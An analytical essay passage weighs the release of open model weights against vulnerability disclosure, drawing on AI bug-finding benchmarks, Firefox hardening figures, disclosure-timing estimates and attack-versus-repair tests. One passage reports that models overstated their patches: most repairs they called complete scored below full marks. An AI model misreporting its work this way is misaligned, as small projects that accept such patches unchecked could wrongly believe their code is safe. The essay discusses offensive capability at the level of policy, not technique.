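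*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models weaker than the leading ones could find 95 publicly recorded flaws that AI systems had originally discovered. The best, a version of GPT-5.6, found 65 in four attempts, and all the runs together found 85. This suggests that weaker models can find most of what a leading model finds, although the search was easier than a real one because the code was known to contain a flaw.

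A single attempt also missed many flaws, finding on average 68% of those that the same model found in four attempts. A defender who scans a program once would therefore miss about 32 of every 100 such flaws, and an attacker who scanned it once with the same model would find at most about 22 of those 32. Using several models helped more than repeating attempts with one. Twelve attempts divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts with the strongest model found 65 for $128.

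Repeated scanning does not help software whose owners never scan it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can find ten flaws in each of 100 programs, that 70 owners scan their code, and that they fix everything they find. If they each scan once, they fix 476 of the 1,000 flaws. If they scan four times, they fix 700, and the remaining 300 are all in the programs nobody scanned. A notice about a flaw in one program does not expose the other 99 in this way, because it gives attackers almost nothing to use against them.

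Even an owner that acts quickly needs many people. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that engineers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and that more than 100 people contributed code. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that many open-source projects have small teams and few security staff, so a published model can create work for them that nobody is available to do.

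Mozilla nonetheless expects defenders to win. In *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team argues that attackers have had the advantage because an expert could spend months looking for one bug that automated tools would miss. If machines can find everything an expert can, defenders can find those bugs cheaply, and an attacker's months of work are worth much less. The team wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

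*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) takes the opposite view of the supply and formally proves that code can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities. The proof uses a program written for teaching, so it is weak evidence about Firefox. The practical question is whether owners can remove flaws within a given model's reach faster than programmers add new ones. Mozilla acknowledged in May that bugs remained in Firefox, and in the autumn Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack six successive versions. The supply may still be shrinking, but half a year of intensive repair by a well-staffed team did not exhaust it.

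### No patch for the model

A patch makes the exploits for one flaw useless, but an attacker with a model can still search for other flaws in that program or others.

Defenders can come closer to a general remedy by redesigning software so that a whole group of flaws is no longer exploitable. Firefox's developers made such a change after outside researchers reported several clever attacks of the same kind. Mozilla's staff later read the records of the AI searches and found many attempts at that kind of attack, which the redesign had stopped. Such a redesign is better than patching bugs one by one, but it takes engineers who know the program well, and users still have to install the new version.

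The closest equivalent to repairing the model has to happen before release. AISI considers it especially important to remove dangerous material from the training data, which lowers the risk, and to give auditors full access to the model, which helps measure it. Removing data probably works less well for hacking than for some other dangers. According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, and its hacking ability came from better reasoning about code and greater independence. Beam's developers kept collections of exploits and malicious software out of its training data, but the model could still carry out standard attacks of known types.

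Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, explain why the usual disclosure timetable doesn't fit a model. Coordinated disclosure works if attackers don't already know of the flaw, if the vendor can write a patch before someone else finds the flaw, and if users can update before attackers work out an exploit from the patch. AI weakens all three conditions. When both sides have the same model, defenders also have more to do, because they must test a patch and get it to users, while an attacker needs only a working exploit.

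Landolt and colleagues estimate the chance that each step succeeds in a given week. A step with a chance of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average times for one flaw follow by addition. For Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 weeks to find the flaw and 1/0.26 to write the exploit, or about seven weeks in all. The vendor has to find the flaw, write and test the patch, and take a week to release it:

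| Model that both sides use | Attacker has an exploit after | Vendor releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

Users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, whichever model the vendor has.

Landolt and colleagues estimate that the vendor finishes before the attacker with GPT-4o, even though they treat the attacker's shorter route as a permanent advantage. The attacker finishes first with newer models only because those models have improved faster at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. The estimates come from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and read published test results, and they could easily be wrong about a three-week difference.

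In their full calculation, Landolt and colleagues treat the release as a game in which each side chooses its best move every week. If both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's losses nearly unchanged. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the frequency falls to 0.26 and the losses fall by more than a quarter. The best length for a defender-first window is 84 days with one flaw to fix and 168 days with two. The calculation handles at most three flaws, and a real model can reveal thousands, so the exact number of days matters less than the finding that more flaws call for a longer window. Landolt and colleagues, unlike Commey, don't let attackers find a substitute, so defenders keep the lead for as long as the developer wishes, which makes long windows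 look better than they are.

### What a model can do that a notice cannot

Owners can use a model to search for flaws in code that outsiders never see, such as a hospital's scheduling program or the control software in a factory. Researchers rarely publish notices about private code, so disclosure has done little to improve it. Owners also have an advantage over attackers, who have to work from outside, because they can give the model the source code, documentation and tests. Open weights let owners do this without sending their code to another company.

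A model can also find flaws before a product ships. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as a programmer submits it. When a scan catches a flaw, the programmer corrects it before any user has the faulty version, so users have no patch to install. Since installation is the slowest stage of repair, this may be the greatest long-run benefit of such models, though it doesn't fix code already on people's machines.

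Models can write patches and tests as well as exploits. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave models 209 known flaws and asked them both to exploit and to repair each one:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Only GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it exploited, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Because models may have read the published fixes for known flaws, Heldt and colleagues also built tests around flaws without public solutions, including some that vendors had not yet patched. They scored these tests from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 for attack and 0.32 for repair, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, also open-weight, scored 0.52 and 0.13. Among closed models, Claude Opus 5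 was much better at attacking and GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better at repairing. Refusals probably don't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low attack score, because it got the same score when run through OpenAI's program for vetted security workers.

Repairs often failed to last. In 115 of the 117 rounds in which one model changed the code and another then attacked it, the attacker won. That figure overstates the attacker's strength, since the attacker could read the patch and also won whenever the repair broke the program. The rounds also continued from one another, so they are not 117 separate trials. The models also claimed too much for their repairs. Of the 12 repairs to unpublished flaws that a model had called complete and whose scores are known, nine got less than full marks. A small project that accepts such patches unchecked could wrongly believe it is safe.

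Heldt and colleagues tested models working alone and did not measure how much the models help people. A good engineer with a model may well repair more flaws than either would separately. But these scores give no reason to assume that a model's ability to write patches cancels out its ability to write exploits.

Many defenders also cannot run the weights on their own hardware. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. In APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), a tester looking for flaws in a moderately sized program spent about $30 per investigation with either Claude Sonnet or the open-weight GLM 5.1, and $150 with Claude Opus. The tester used GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers because a smaller model that would fit on a workstation could not carry out the procedure. Software owners who have to use a hosted model lose the privacy of a local one.

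Developers can also host a model and let people use it without giving them the weights, but researchers can't do the same with a flaw because anyone who learns its details keeps them. OpenAI has admitted thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams to its trusted access program, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Defenders could get most of the benefits in this part of the comparison from a hosted model, apart from privacy and control over the software. That weakens the case for publishing the weights, if hosts admit small organizations and don't block their work.

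### Harms that no patch can reach

Software is an unusually favorable case for publication because vendors can send repairs over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast it with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Some software is nearly as hard to fix, such as programs in old routers that no longer receive updates. A model that can find flaws in those devices helps attackers much more than defenders.

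The problem is worse still in biology, where people cannot download protection against a new virus. Someone has to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine or treatment, and in some cases nobody succeeds. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and notes that AI may increase that advantage.

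Knowledge of attacks also varies in how much it helps defenders. They can use a list of a program's vulnerabilities to repair it, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe observe that plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker. Models that can hack are closer to the software case, but the same weights may also contain abilities closer to the nuclear one.

A developer who releases a model's weights publishes all its abilities together, whereas a researcher can publish one flaw and keep quiet about another. Someone who releases a general model because it is useful for repairing software also releases any ability it has to help with pathogens or fraud. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly worried about fraud and deception, which exploit ordinary human trust. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't just stop relying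 on voices. Their pessimism about AI therefore applies less to hacking than to these other uses. A developer could reasonably judge a model's hacking ability safe to publish and still withhold the weights because of biology. Removing data before training may work better for biology than for hacking, since dangerous biology is a narrower body of knowledge than programming.

### Which findings carry over

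Some findings of the disclosure studies describe users, who behave the same way whoever finds the flaw. Others depend on a notice that names one flaw and one vendor, and those lose most of their force:

| Finding about published flaws | Carries over to open weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users install patches slowly | Yes | The same people install the same kind of patches, only more of them |
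| A patch helps attackers find the flaw | Yes, and more strongly | A model can study the patch and write the exploit |
| Attacks start sooner after publication | Weakly | This holds for each flaw that people go on to announce, but the weights themselves identify no flaw |
| Exploit code probably adds many attacks but few newly exploited flaws | Weakly | A model also spares attackers work, but it can produce exploits that nobody has written |
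| Attackers use only a few percent of published flaws | Weakly | They may use more when exploits are cheap to write |
| A head start for selected defenders reduces early attacks | Weakly | The defenders must cover far more software |
| Publicity makes vendors patch faster | No | Nobody has told any particular vendor what to fix |
| Vendors fix most flaws before a private deadline | No | Nobody can patch a model's future findings |
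| Others rediscover 6% to 20% of flaws a year | No | People who use the same model search in similar ways |

Losing the publicity finding hurts the case for openness most, because Schneier's defense of full disclosure relied on publicity to put pressure on vendors. Released weights may worry vendors in general, and firms that can afford it may search their code sooner. But customers cannot see which flaws a vendor has neglected, so they have little reason to complain.

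Slow installation, by contrast, is just as much of a problem under any release policy. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) judged that the technology favors defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The two views are compatible if installation is slow now but can improve, and improving it doesn't require settling the argument about weights.

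The figure of a few percent of flaws exploited is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how much it is low because exploit writers are scarce and how much because many flaws are not worth attacking even with a free exploit. If scarcity is the main reason, a published model could multiply the number of flaws that attackers exploit. The old exploit-code studies could not predict that increase, because public code existed for only a minority of flaws.

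Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could run the model on widely used software, report the flaws it finds, and wait for the disclosure deadlines to pass. Under Anthropic's new limits, the wait would be 30 to 45 days from the last report. Vendors would then have the same incentive to patch those flaws as under coordinated disclosure. The developer would need to scan more than once, preferably with different models, and send no more reports than maintainers can handle. It would also have to decide what to do if a serious flaw is still unpatched at its deadline, because releasing the weights would then give attackers a good chance of finding it.
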